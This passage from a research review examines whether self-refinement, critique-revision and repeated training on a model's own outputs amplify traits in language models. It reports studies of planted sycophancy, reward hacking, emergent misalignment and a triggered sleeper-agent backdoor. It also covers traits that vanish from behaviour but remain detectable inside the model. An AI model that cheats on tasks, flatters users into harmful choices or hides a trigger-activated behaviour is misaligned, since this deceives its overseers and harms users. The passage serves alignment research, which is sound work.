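| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +7.8 | 24% | −0.7 |
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −11.6 | 80% | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −5.3 | 76% | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | +0.1 | 48% | +1.2 |

Elsewhere in the paper, reward hacking falls by an average of 9.9 points after self-refinement. That average seems to include two runs at 70 billion parameters, and the counts imply that reward hacking fell in neither.

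The sycophancy result is noisy. Its standard deviation across 25 runs was 16.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 15 points for the average rise. The true interval is wider, because this calculation assumes the runs are independent, but each model was used for five of them. None of the self-refinement results in the table passes the paper's significance threshold after correction for 28 comparisons. The falls in reward hacking and emergent misalignment are somewhat more reliable because they are larger relative to their spread.

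The "ambiance" rule is the flaw most like an unstated habit, since a reviewer has no moral reason to object to it. It persisted at about the same level. But the model's answer in that task is a single number, so there is very little to add or remove in a revision.

Africa and Mani don't report how often the flaws appeared in drafts and in revisions, so we can't tell whether the model became more sycophantic because its revisions were more sycophantic than its drafts, or because training generalised in some other way.

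### Was it the refining?

Greedy self-training left sycophancy almost flat, so training a model on its own answers doesn't seem to make it more sycophantic on its own. This points to the refining or selecting step as the cause. The result also counts against sharpening as the main cause, because greedy sampling is the most extreme form of sharpening, yet neither sycophancy nor reward hacking rose, even though both started above 75%.

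The evidence for refinement in particular is weaker. Africa and Mani compared self-refinement with greedy self-training on the same models and seeds and found no statistically significant difference in sycophancy (p > 0.17). The methods also differ in sampling. They argue that this matters less for self-refinement because it starts from a greedy draft, but the learner trains only on the refined answer, which isn't greedy.

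Multi-view consistency is a cleaner comparison because it trains on the model's greedy answers, as greedy self-training does, but leaves out prompts on which the model contradicted itself. Sycophancy rose 7.2 points more with this filter than without it. The model may agree with the user more consistently across formats than it repeats a calculation, in which case the filter would keep more of the sycophantic answers. But the difference was only narrowly significant (p = 0.042), and no other text-producing method differed significantly from greedy self-training on sycophancy.

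A larger problem is that most of the average rise seems to come from one model. Averaged over the five text-producing methods, sycophancy rose 19.8 points in the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and fell 0.2 points in its instruction-tuned version. The average rise across all five smaller models was only about 4 points, so the average change in the other three must have been close to zero.

Africa and Mani conclude that RLHF protects a model against this kind of amplification. That may be true of Llama, but two of the other three models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, were also not instruction-tuned, and their sycophancy can't have risen much on average. The difference between the two versions of Llama could also be a ceiling effect, if the instruction-tuned one already agreed with nearly every wrong answer. And RLHF does not protect against sycophancy in general. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026)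 shows that it increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among high-reward answers, which is much the same condition as in Africa and Mani's Proposition 3.2.

Their strongest statistic is also weaker evidence than it seems. Across all seven methods, sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs, which would be extremely unlikely if rises and falls were equally common. But this test counts a run with no change as a failure to fall, and a model that agrees with every wrong answer before and after training shows no change. In another control, where an outside reward model picked the answers, sycophancy failed to fall in 18 of 20 runs but rose by only 1.5 points on average.

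Some evidence from models that aren't being trained makes it more plausible that refinement has an effect. Jittham (2026) tested six models on 200 statements in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* and found that feedback, reconsideration and repeated refinement all gave the models more chances to drift toward agreement. Their average accuracy fell by 6.3 points, so they mostly weren't correcting mistakes.

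The amount of reasoning a model can write out may matter here. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when models can't finish their reasoning, sycophancy and self-correction behave like a single tendency to change the answer. When models have enough space to reason, the two become distinct and self-correction becomes the larger effect. Africa and Mani capped drafts and refinements at 256 tokens each, which is enough to find the greatest common divisor of two small numbers, but a longer limit might have allowed more self-correction.

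### Brittle flaws and coherent flaws

Africa and Mani's explanation is that consistency training tends to weaken brittle flaws, because they take a different form each time, and strengthens coherent flaws, because they are stable across prompts and samples. They class reward hacking and emergent misalignment as brittle and sycophancy as coherent.

They first rule out the simpler explanation that the methods pick unusually good or bad answers. By Proposition 3.2, that would require the flaw's frequency to vary with the score. When they sorted answers by score, the frequency usually differed by less than 10 points between the highest and lowest groups. If it rose linearly by 10 points across the score percentiles, picking the best of three answers would add only about 2.5 points, because the best of three sits on average at the 75th percentile instead of the 50th. That can't explain the 27.7-point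 fall in reward hacking under diverse decoding.

It could explain part of the 4.2-point rise in sycophancy under self-confidence. But the sycophancy curves were also nearly flat, which fits poorly with Africa and Mani's view that selection contributes to the rise.

They found a clear slope only for reward hacking in the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, where the highest-scoring answers showed it less often. Proposition 3.2 then predicts that reward hacking will fall, and in that model it did, by 14.9 points on average. They instead connect the slope with a rise they saw in larger models, which seems mistaken because the slope predicts a fall.

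A second experiment varied $k$, the number of answers to choose from, between 1 and 16. A single answer, with no selection, reduced reward hacking about as much as any larger number did. If selection were responsible, the reduction should have grown with $k$. However, the experiment covered only one model and one flaw, and the differences are tiny. The starting rate was 22.78%, which is 41 out of 180, and nearly all the reported changes are multiples of 1/41, so they are almost certainly relative changes in a count of 41 hacks. If so, the best result at $k = 1$, a 22% reduction, means nine fewer hacks, or 5 percentage points. For self-confidence, the gap between $k = 1$ and $k = 16$ is three answers.

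The source of the answers seemed to matter more. When Africa and Mani replaced half of the flawed model's answers with answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama without the flaw, the reduction in reward hacking doubled from 19.5% to 39%. With answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the reduction shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%. These also appear to be relative changes. The 19.5% and 24.9% figures both describe the condition with no answers replaced, so differences of about 5 percentage points are probably noise. Africa and Mani conclude that the effect comes mostly from the difference between the training text and the model's ordinary output. This fits the results, but it doesn't explain why one flaw grows and another shrinks.

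Testing that explanation requires a measure of coherence that is independent of the outcome. Africa and Mani used Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the answers of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned models on identical prompts. The divergence was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely.

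This comparison measures how much two models differ, not how stable one model's flaw is when the prompt changes. The tasks alone could also explain the gap, since there are only a few ways to confirm a greatest common divisor and many ways to cheat on a mixture of coding, writing and grading tasks. The paper makes the comparison for only two of the four flaws. It leaves out emergent misalignment, which it defines as "coherent, broad misbehavior" but still groups with the brittle flaws.

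The larger models are a further difficulty. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently. This may be right, but their explanation can't be tested if a flaw is judged coherent because it grew. The ten runs for each flaw also come from only two flawed models, each trained with five methods.

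The two methods that match responses with and without a misleading cue had the largest effects. They reduced reward hacking by about 50 points and emergent misalignment by about 17, but raised sycophancy by 10 to 19. Models trained this way averaged 26–28% on MMLU, compared with about 52% under the other methods. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%, so these models might have stopped hacking because they could no longer do the tasks.

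Earlier studies had used the same two methods to reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting model. An ordinary model usually answers well when the misleading cue is absent, so the training spreads good behaviour. If sycophancy has been planted in the model, its sycophantic answers become the training target. *Two more methods for consistency training*, a follow-up that Africa supervised, found that one of these methods also reduced expressions of frustration in Gemma, and that the best method depended on the problem.

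*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides more independent evidence that emergent misalignment is brittle. Tagade and colleagues asked each misaligned model "Who are you?" 100 times and grouped similar answers. Most of the models gave many different accounts of themselves and often failed to name their developer. Tagade and colleagues conclude that the training had destabilised the model's usual character without replacing it with a coherent bad one. But GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still described itself normally, and a model with a muddled identity might still misbehave consistently. Testing the explanation properly would require measuring how consistently each flaw appears before consistency training and using that to predict whether it grows.

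### A rise in help with harmful requests

Almost every model became more willing to help with harmful requests, whatever happened to its planted flaw. Africa and Mani tested this with StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores how much real help a model gives with forbidden requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 after it, and 489 of 494 runs showed a rise. (One passage in the appendix treats higher scores as safer, but on this benchmark they mean more harmful help.)

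This is hard to read as amplification of the planted flaws, because in 46.5% of the runs the flaw became less common while the StrongREJECT score rose. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also found, in *An Emergent Mirage*, that StrongREJECT is not a good measure of emergent misalignment. Emergently misaligned models give harmful answers to innocent questions, but their answers to harmful questions change little.

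A general effect of fine-tuning seems more likely. Even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, saw refusals collapse when they repeatedly trained safe models to answer as those models would after a harmless cue such as "Excellent".

The scores may also have started near zero because planting a flaw had made the models bad at answering anything outside a narrow task. Useless answers to harmful requests score low even if the model doesn't refuse. Further training might then have restored some general ability, including the ability to give harmful answers. A control group trained on unrelated text from another source would help separate these explanations, but the study doesn't have one.

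### Can a misaligned model correct itself?

Some evidence suggests that misaligned models can recognise their own misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models rate themselves as more harmful after the training that misaligns them than they do before it or after they are realigned.

Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, added self-review to the training of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the insecure-code task known to produce emergent misalignment. During this training, the model also judged its answers to other questions against Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids harming people. If it judged an answer unethical, it wrote an ethical alternative. DPO then trained the model to favour the alternative over the original, with a tenth of the weight of the main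 training objective.

A larger Qwen model scored the results for alignment from 0 to 100. Over five runs, models with self-review averaged 91, models with no protection 85, and models trained with a version of Constitutional AI 87. The last two scores varied by about 2 points between runs, so this version of Constitutional AI had no clear benefit. The scores also make the results look worse than they were, since the judge sometimes gave 85 or 90 to answers it merely disagreed with.

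Self-review also restored models that had already become misaligned, from every checkpoint that Kolář tried. It did not detect a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave only after a trigger, while the bad behaviour was dormant. It did detect and correct the behaviour once the trigger had activated it.

It isn't clear which model did the reviewing. According to Kolář's abstract, it was a frozen copy of the model, but in the method section the model reviews itself and the frozen copy is only the reference model for DPO. If the reviewer was a clean copy from before the bad training, it was closer to an outside supervisor than to a flawed model criticising itself.

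The ethical alternative also isn't a revision in the usual sense, because the prompt that produces it contains the question but not the original answer. The model therefore can't copy a phrase from its first attempt. The Three Laws condemn harm directly, so the experiment tests a disposition that the principles address and doesn't show what would happen to one they never mention, such as a tic or a taste.

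Kolář's attempts to train on the good answers alone, without the bad ones for contrast, failed. Africa and Mani did reduce emergent misalignment by training only on refined answers, but their model had already finished its bad training, while Kolář's was still training on insecure code at the same time.

Many kinds of training can repair a model once the bad training is over. Tagade and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4.1 on correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general-knowledge questions, or recognising its own writing. Each reduced its average misalignment score from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly found that most kinds of aligned data lowered emergent misalignment in three open models, whether or not the data was related to the original flaw. Training on any reasonable answers might therefore have had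 a similar effect to self-refinement, so the fall after self-refinement doesn't establish that the model noticed its mistakes.

The content of the answers still matters. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) had an outside model correct bad medical advice, then briefly trained misaligned models on the corrections. This reduced their rate of misaligned answers by 12.5 points more than training on the same amount of ordinary chat data. In a separate experiment, Epifano had the bad data rewritten before training. Paraphrases that kept the bad advice had no clear benefit. Telling the rewriter to model a careful, harm-avoiding assistant had no measurable benefit over simply asking for correct answers. By analogy, training a flawed model on its own revisions should repair it only as far as those revisions correct the advice.

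Differences in answer length can distort these comparisons. Rao and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice and found that as few as 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse the effect. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of this rapid recovery disappeared when they matched the lengths. Refined answers may differ in length from a model's usual answers, and Africa and Mani did not control for this when they measured emergent misalignment.

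Training on a misaligned model's own writing can also make a model misaligned. Tagade and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on misaligned models' descriptions of themselves, and it became at least as misaligned as if it had trained on the data that made those models misaligned. If GPT-4.1 ended up worse than the models that wrote the descriptions, that would be amplification, but the descriptions involved no attempt to review or improve anything.

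## Does a disposition grow when the training is repeated?

A model trained on its own rewrites may write training text for its successor, so a small change in one round could build up over several. Roe and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested this by planting a trait in a model and then training a chain of models, each on text from the one before. In most chains the trait held steady or faded. It grew reliably only when each model was trained with DPO starting from the previous model's weights.

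The seven planted traits were a mystical, effusive tone called "bliss", superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, misalignment in the form of risky financial advice, and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. All of these are more substantial than a verbal tic, but few sets of principles would mention superstition or Nvidia, so some of the traits come close to unstated dispositions.

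To start a chain, the researchers fine-tuned an initial model on a small set of examples of the trait, which gave them a seed model. The seed model then answered everyday questions about work, health and personal dilemmas. For the next cycle they went back to the initial model, fine-tuned it on those answers, and had the result answer questions in turn:

$$M_j = \text{FineTune}(M_{\text{initial}}, D_j), \qquad D_{j+1} \sim M_j.$$

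The trait passes to the learner only through the text $D_j$. This is shared-base training, because the writer has the trait and the learner is an earlier version of the same model that lacks it.

GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait, from 1 to 100. A chain counts as amplification if any model from the fourth cycle onward meets the 15-point rule. Noise could produce a pass at any of several cycles, so the test is fairly easy to pass, but few chains did.

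### Imitation mostly preserves a trait or loses it

Traits survived better when each model passed on more text. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, bliss stayed at about the same level, and with enough seed examples it lasted at least 20 cycles. Traits often disappeared when there were only a few dozen answers per cycle.

Imperfect imitation should weaken a trait with each cycle. If each learner starts without the trait and covers 90% of the distance to the model that wrote its training data, 35% of the trait is left after ten cycles. More data brings the learner closer to that model, but is no reason to expect the learner to go past it.

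The researchers also trained models on free-form documents, as a small-scale imitation of pretraining on web text. Of 270 such chains, 12 showed amplification. In the clearest cases, each model passed only 30 documents to the next. When the researchers raised the number to 50, the same traits held steady or faded.

Growth in the chat experiments was just as sensitive to small changes. The lucky trait grew in a chain that began with 24 seed examples and passed on 30 or 40 answers per cycle. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. The researchers then repeated some of the successful chains with new random seeds, keeping the same seed model. Growth recurred in 0 of 10 runs of one chain for the lucky trait and 5 of 10 runs of one for sycophancy. Across all these repeats, it recurred in 43 of 170 runs, 36 of them for hopelessness. When the researchers also retrained the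 seed model, it recurred in 1 of 170.

Hopelessness probably stands out because it switches on so abruptly. In the chains that were repeated, going from 14 to 16 seed examples raised the seed model's score from about 5 to about 40, and two more examples raised it past 80. One of these chains used 16 seed examples and passed on 40 answers per cycle. If a score of 40 meant that 40% of the answers were hopeless, the next model would again have trained on 16 hopeless examples, along with 24 ordinary ones. A chance difference of two or three hopeless examples could then have switched the trait fully on or off. Because the seed examples were all hopeless, some of this growth may only have brought the answers closer to the original data.

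### Growth usually damaged the writing

In the chat and document chains that did amplify a disposition, the text usually became incoherent. The luckiest model nearly reached the maximum score with answers that were mostly luck-related emojis. Hopeless models apologised over and over or repeated the user's question word for word. Roe and colleagues call this incoherence a natural shield, because a developer would be unlikely to release such a model.

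A disposition can grow without making a model's answers incoherent. Models whose sycophancy grew kept writing fluently, and they praised people for stopping their medication or maxing out their credit cards. Their answers did fall into the template "You're not just X, you're Y", but that is much easier to miss than a page of emojis. There's also little reason to expect a modest disposition to reduce coherence. A model that went from complimenting 10% of its users to complimenting 40% would still write good answers.

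The tiny datasets may also have contributed to the collapse. A model trained on 30 answers from a model that was itself trained on 30 answers has little to keep its writing varied.

### DPO that continues from the previous model

In the DPO chains, each cycle trained the latest model further, treating its answers as preferred over the initial model's, as if users always preferred the newest version.

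With 80 or more pairs per cycle, the lucky trait grew in every run on Qwen3-4B. Bliss also grew strongly, contempt for humanity moderately, and misalignment hardly at all. The early models scored about the same as the initial one, so a difference between two checkpoints too small for the judge to notice was enough to start the growth. This matters for unstated dispositions because nobody may be measuring them.

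Coherence scores mostly stayed high, dropping sharply in only three lucky runs, all with aggressive settings. Sentences became much shorter, as when one bliss model consoled a user with "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." The researchers also measured the average number of next tokens that were plausible under the model at each step. This number rose along with the trait until coherence broke down, so the models weren't just settling on a stock phrase.

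When the researchers restarted every DPO cycle from the initial model, growth mostly vanished. But continuing from the latest weights wasn't enough by itself to produce growth. When they repeatedly fine-tuned a single model on its own documents, with no restarts and no rejected answers, they found no amplification. The table compares these results.

| Training in each cycle | Learner starts from | Arrangement | Result |
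|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating chat answers | Initial model | Shared-base | Mostly held steady or faded |
| Imitating chat answers (hopelessness) | Latest model | Same-checkpoint | Grew in some settings, much as with restarts |
| Imitating documents | Initial model | Shared-base | Grew in 12 of 270 chains |
| Imitating documents | Latest model | Same-checkpoint | No growth |
| DPO against older answers | Latest model | Same-checkpoint for the chosen answers | Grew reliably for most traits |
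| DPO against older answers | Initial model | Shared-base | Mostly held steady or faded |

Restarting each DPO cycle from the initial model limits how much a trait can grow, because one cycle can move a model only so far. Suppose each cycle raises the log-odds of a trait by 0.5, whatever the gap between chosen and rejected answers. (This is a fair approximation for AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, which rescales its updates so that their size depends little on the size of the gradient.) A trait that begins at 10% reaches about 15% after one cycle. After eight cycles, it reaches 86% if each cycle continues from the last, but is still at about 15% if each starts from the initial model, since every model is then only one step away from it.

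Two further results fit this account. Traits still grew reliably when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back, even though models two cycles apart differ very little. When the researchers restarted each cycle but took a much longer step, with 600 pairs and a constant learning rate, the score rose slightly and stopped rising after the second cycle. DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model did little to limit drift in the continued chains, because the researchers replaced the reference with the latest checkpoint at every cycle.

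Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many DPO cycles a developer runs in succession on the same model. The advice seems sound for their set-up, but it is based on small models, at most a few hundred pairs per cycle, and a simulated preference that does not weaken as the trait grows stronger. Real users might stop preferring a superstitious assistant well before it reached the maximum score.

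### A trait can disappear from behaviour and remain in the model

A chain of models can also pass on a trait through text unrelated to it, and this transfer fades too. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended the owl experiment to ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 90 answers about owls and had it continue 30,000 lists of numbers. They kept only the continuations that contained no words and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Each copy then wrote the lists used to train the next one.

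They ran three such lineages and asked each model 20 questions inviting it to choose an animal. The models trained on owl text mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation trained on numbers and to 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. In each lineage, every later generation mentioned owls far less often than the model that started it. The decline slowed in later generations, but ten generations are too few to tell whether the rate would have reached zero.

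The researchers also looked for the preference inside the models. Let $h(M, q)$ be the activations of model $M$ at a chosen layer, once it has read question $q$ but not yet begun to answer. Fine-tuning on owl text shifts these activations, and the average shift is

$$d = \operatorname{mean}_q\big[h(M_{\text{owl}}, q) - h(M_{\text{base}}, q)\big].$$

They measured how far a later model $M$ had moved from the original model in the same direction, $\hat v \cdot [h(M,q) - h(M_{\text{base}},q)]$. They built the direction $\hat v$ from the owl models of the other two lineages, so that no model was compared with its own ancestor. By this measure, the tenth generation kept about 57% of the original shift at the layer they used most.

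When the researchers removed Qwen's default system prompt, which had been present throughout training, the tenth-generation models mentioned owls in 0 of 180 answers, but the probe still gave a positive reading on every question. The models trained on owl text kept mentioning owls about 80% of the time without the prompt, so a model can still express the preference when the prompt is removed.

A positive reading is weak evidence by itself. One control direction, built from two sets of questions about dolphins, also gave positive readings. A failed lineage that never acquired the preference gave them too, although its readings fell to about zero when the system prompt was empty.

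Vo and colleagues therefore added a steering test. They measured the average shift in activations from the original model to a tenth-generation model, then added it to the original model's activations as it wrote. With no default prompt, the steered model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers. Shifts taken from the failed lineage and from a lineage with no planted preference produced no mentions of owls. The latest models had evidently kept something specific to owls. But the added shift was very large, at 93% of the usual size of the activations, so the test doesn't show that the preference would return in ordinary use.

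The three lineages also aren't typical. The researchers chose two of them because an unusually large share of the owl model's answers passed the filter. In the failed lineage, only 444 of 30,000 answers passed. When the researchers cut a successful lineage's data to 444 examples, owl mentions in the next model fell from 36.7% to 3.9%.

A developer who tests for a planted disposition after critique-revision training could mistakenly conclude that the training had removed it if they use the wrong system prompt. The probe would help only with a disposition the developer already knew about, because building it requires a model that clearly has the trait.

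### Why some earlier experiments found growth

Wang reported a more worrying result in GPT-2. The experiment began by training the model on 1,518 news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. A classifier then rated 53.7% of the model's own articles as right-leaning. With repeated training on the model's output, that share rose to 67.6% in the sixth generation and then levelled off.

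The way the model wrote its articles probably explains much of the difference from Roe and colleagues' results. GPT-2 continued passages from the real articles by always choosing the most likely next token (greedy decoding), and each generation trained on the results five times. Greedy decoding is the most extreme form of sharpening, and ten generations of it can turn a slight lean into a strong one. Greedy self-training doesn't always have this effect, though. Africa and Mani saw no rise in sycophancy after one round.

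Wang's simulation supports this reading. It replaces the language model with a simple curve fitted to numbers between 0 and 1. The curve grows more peaked and drifts toward the initial bias when each fit weights the samples by the previous curve's density. With unweighted fitting, it stays stable for ten generations. Weighting a large sample by the density that produced it effectively squares that density, just as sampling at temperature 0.5 squares a model's token probabilities before rescaling them. Standard fine-tuning applies no such weights, so the simulation shows growth from sharpening, not from self-training in general.

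The measurements are also hard to interpret once the text collapses. By the tenth generation, one article about immigration was largely the words "the president" repeated, yet the classifier still gave it a 58% chance of leaning right. Wang argues that the bias and the collapse are separate, partly because they correlate with different neurons. Of the 9,216 neurons, changes in 3,243 correlated with the bias and changes in 1,033 with the quality of the text, and 389 were in both groups. Two unrelated sets of those sizes would share about 364, which gives the argument some support.

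Keeping 10% real articles in every round prevented the collapse and brought the right-leaning share down to 41.9%. In a second experiment that began with only centrist articles, the centrist share still rose from 72.9% to 88.2% despite the same remedy. The real articles in that mix were all centrist, so the model may just have been learning from them.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) provide newer evidence of growth in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on short professional biographies that it had completed itself. They tested how much better it recognised people's professions when their gender fitted the stereotype, as with female nurses. Their measure of this gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds when each round continued from the latest model, and to 17.9 when each round started afresh.

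Nearly all of the rise with restarts came in the first round, after which the gap moved between about 14 and 18, so it doesn't look like compounding. With continued training, the model's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, also fell from 42.1% to 32.1%, and a weaker model may rely more on stereotypes. When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples instead of completing real ones, the gap under continued training rose to 18.8 and then fell to 13.5. But in the continued runs that completed real biographies, the score on a separate test of gender bias rose steadily from 0.51 to 1.02. Proskurina and colleagues report no error bars, so it's hard to tell how much of the movement is noise.

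Another difference, which may matter more for real assistants, is where the trait came from. Roe and colleagues planted their traits, so every restart brought back a model that lacked them. GPT-2's political lean and Qwen's gender stereotypes came from pretraining, so a fresh copy of the model already has them. Restarting can't dilute these traits, which agrees with the theory of iterated learning that Ren and colleagues apply to language models. Many of an assistant's unstated dispositions presumably come from pretraining too, so experiments with planted traits may make them look easier to lose than they are. Pretraining explains why such biases would persist, but growth still needs another cause, such as sharpening or selection.

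### Loops in which someone chooses the text

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, analyse what happens when selection repeats indefinitely. In their model, a company samples several outputs, picks among them with a bias toward those it likes, and trains the next model on its picks. The public then makes its own selection from what the new model produces. Each chooser follows the Bradley–Terry rule, under which an output with reward $r(x)$ wins against competitors $y_1, \dots, y_{K-1}$ with probability

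$$\frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + \sum_{j} e^{r(y_j)}}.$$

If both choosers agree on the set $A$ of best possible outputs, the share of everything well outside that set shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Within $A$, the final distribution is the initial one rescaled:

$$p_\infty(x) = \frac{p_0(x)}{\int_A p_0(z)\,dz} \quad \text{for } x \in A.$$

Under this formula, a disposition that the choosers ignore can grow if it correlates with their goal, but only up to a limit. Suppose they care only about harmlessness, and the initial model compliments users in 10% of all its answers but in 15% of its most harmless ones. Endless selection would then raise the compliment rate to 15%. If the choosers also liked compliments even slightly, all else being equal, the rate would eventually reach 100%.

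The result assumes that preferences never change and that each model learns its training distribution perfectly. In a test with GPT-2, where both choosers favored sentences of exactly four words, the average length settled at four within ten rounds. The test measured sentence length, which the choosers selected for, so it isn't evidence about unstated dispositions.

The findings of Falahati and colleagues are consistent with those of Roe and colleagues. Imitation without selection does nothing to strengthen a trait, while selection and continued DPO push the model in the same direction each time the training is repeated.

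### Adding a critique to the loop

No model in these loops critiqued its own draft and rewrote it under written principles. The models trained on raw text, selected text, or a preference for newer text over older text. Revision could change the outcome because it can add a disposition again in every round, even after a restart.

The editor described earlier removes 30% of existing compliments and adds one to 5% of the other drafts. Suppose the original model compliments users 10% of the time, every cycle restarts training from that model, and training moves the compliment rate 80% of the way to the rate in the training data. Without revision, any excess over 10% fades over successive cycles. With one revision per cycle, the rate settles at 12.5%, compared with 14.3% if training continues from the latest model. Restarting would therefore reduce this kind of amplification but not remove it.

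DPO on drafts and revisions could amplify a disposition much further. In Roe and colleagues' chains, an older model supplied the contrast. With DPO on drafts and revisions, the latest model would write both the rejected draft and the chosen revision. Each cycle could then strengthen the disposition again, as long as the model's revisions added it more often than they removed it.

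## What has been seen in constitutional and commercial training runs?

Most of the traits that Roe and colleagues planted held steady or faded. Several traits that nobody planted have grown in real training runs and in researchers' reproductions of them. Most of this growth appeared after a stage that used a reward or a preference judgment. The evidence that training on revised text caused any of it is much weaker.

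### Reassurance in the 2022 models

Bai and colleagues found that too much reinforcement learning made some of their models' answers to harmful requests overly harsh. Overtrained models could also add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies to red-team prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model rejected the idea as false and harmful, but also told the user that it was normal to wonder and that they were worthy exactly as they were.

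Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. The preference model presumably scored kind answers above unkind ones, which is sensible on average, but prolonged training to raise those scores produced kindness that no longer helped the user.

The principles don't contain the sentence itself, but some of them encourage its warmth. One of the sixteen principles for the supervised stage is to make the revision closer to what a "thoughtful, empathetic, caring, sensitive friend or therapist would say". Random draws would have assigned that principle to about 46,000 of the 731,000 revisions, and some of its tone probably survived when the model revised those answers again under other principles. Five of the sixteen principles for the reinforcement stage favor answers that are polite, friendly, pleasant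 or cordial, but none of them calls for comfort in reply to a racist question.

The reinforcement stage clearly made the habit of reassuring people worse, since it was a fault of over-trained models. But Bai and colleagues give examples of it and no rates, so we can't tell how often the model reassured people before that stage. A milder version also appears in sample answers that they don't present as over-trained. At least three of these contain "I'm here to support you", including a reply to someone who asked whether Asians can be trusted.

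Bai and colleagues tried several remedies. They rewrote some principles to discourage over-reactive or accusatory answers, and they used a mixture of principles for the preference labels instead of a single one. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it usually assigned its choice a probability close to 1, and models trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% helped. So a trait's growth may depend on how confident the feedback model is as well as on which answer it prefers. The researchers assessed most of these remedies by reading the outputs, so it's unclear how much each one reduced the reassurance.

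### Goblins at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a much fuller account of a verbal tic that grew over several generations of ChatGPT models. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for specific tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

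The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found that it was concentrated in the optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality's system prompt asked for an enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension through playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

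A playful prompt could explain some of that difference without any training. OpenAI therefore compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward intended to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets, though that figure doesn't show by how much. As in Young's theory, rewarding one trait, playfulness, also increased another that tended to accompany it.

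OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but the tic also spread to responses without that prompt, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion. If training raises the log-odds of a rare word equally in two settings, the word's frequency grows by about the same factor in both. For example, a rise from 1 in 100 responses to 3 in 100 under one prompt would come with a rise from about 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 elsewhere. The second increase is tiny in absolute terms, but it applies across far more conversations.

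Up to this point, the reward explains the growth. OpenAI then describes a second route, which is closer to critique-revision training. Some of the rewarded outputs contain the tic, developers reuse model outputs as fine-tuning data, and the next model becomes more comfortable producing the tic. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". It also led investigators to other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

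Reusing a model's outputs to train its successor could matter even if this only transfers the tic. A successor trained afresh might otherwise lack most of what its predecessor learned from the reward. If it first imitates the predecessor's outputs, it starts with the tic, and any further reward for the tic makes it more frequent.

GPT-5.5 used creature words more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. This fits the reuse explanation, but the faulty reward may instead have acted on GPT-5.5 directly, because its training started before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but didn't report a run with only one of these changes. The episode is strong evidence that rewarding a requested style can amplify an unrequested word, but only suggestive evidence that fine-tuning on a model's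 own text adds to the growth.

Judging by OpenAI's account, none of the text in this loop was a revision. The same loop could arise in critique-revision training if developers scored revisions for a desired style and reused the highest-scoring ones.

### Emojis and endless goodbyes

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) is a small replication and the case closest to the 2022 recipe. Zhang first taught Llama 3-8B, a small open model from Meta, to hold conversations. The model then answered harmful questions, criticised its answers and revised them using Anthropic's published principles. Zhang fine-tuned on 10,000 of the revised conversations, apparently starting from the checkpoint that had written them, which would make this same-checkpoint training.

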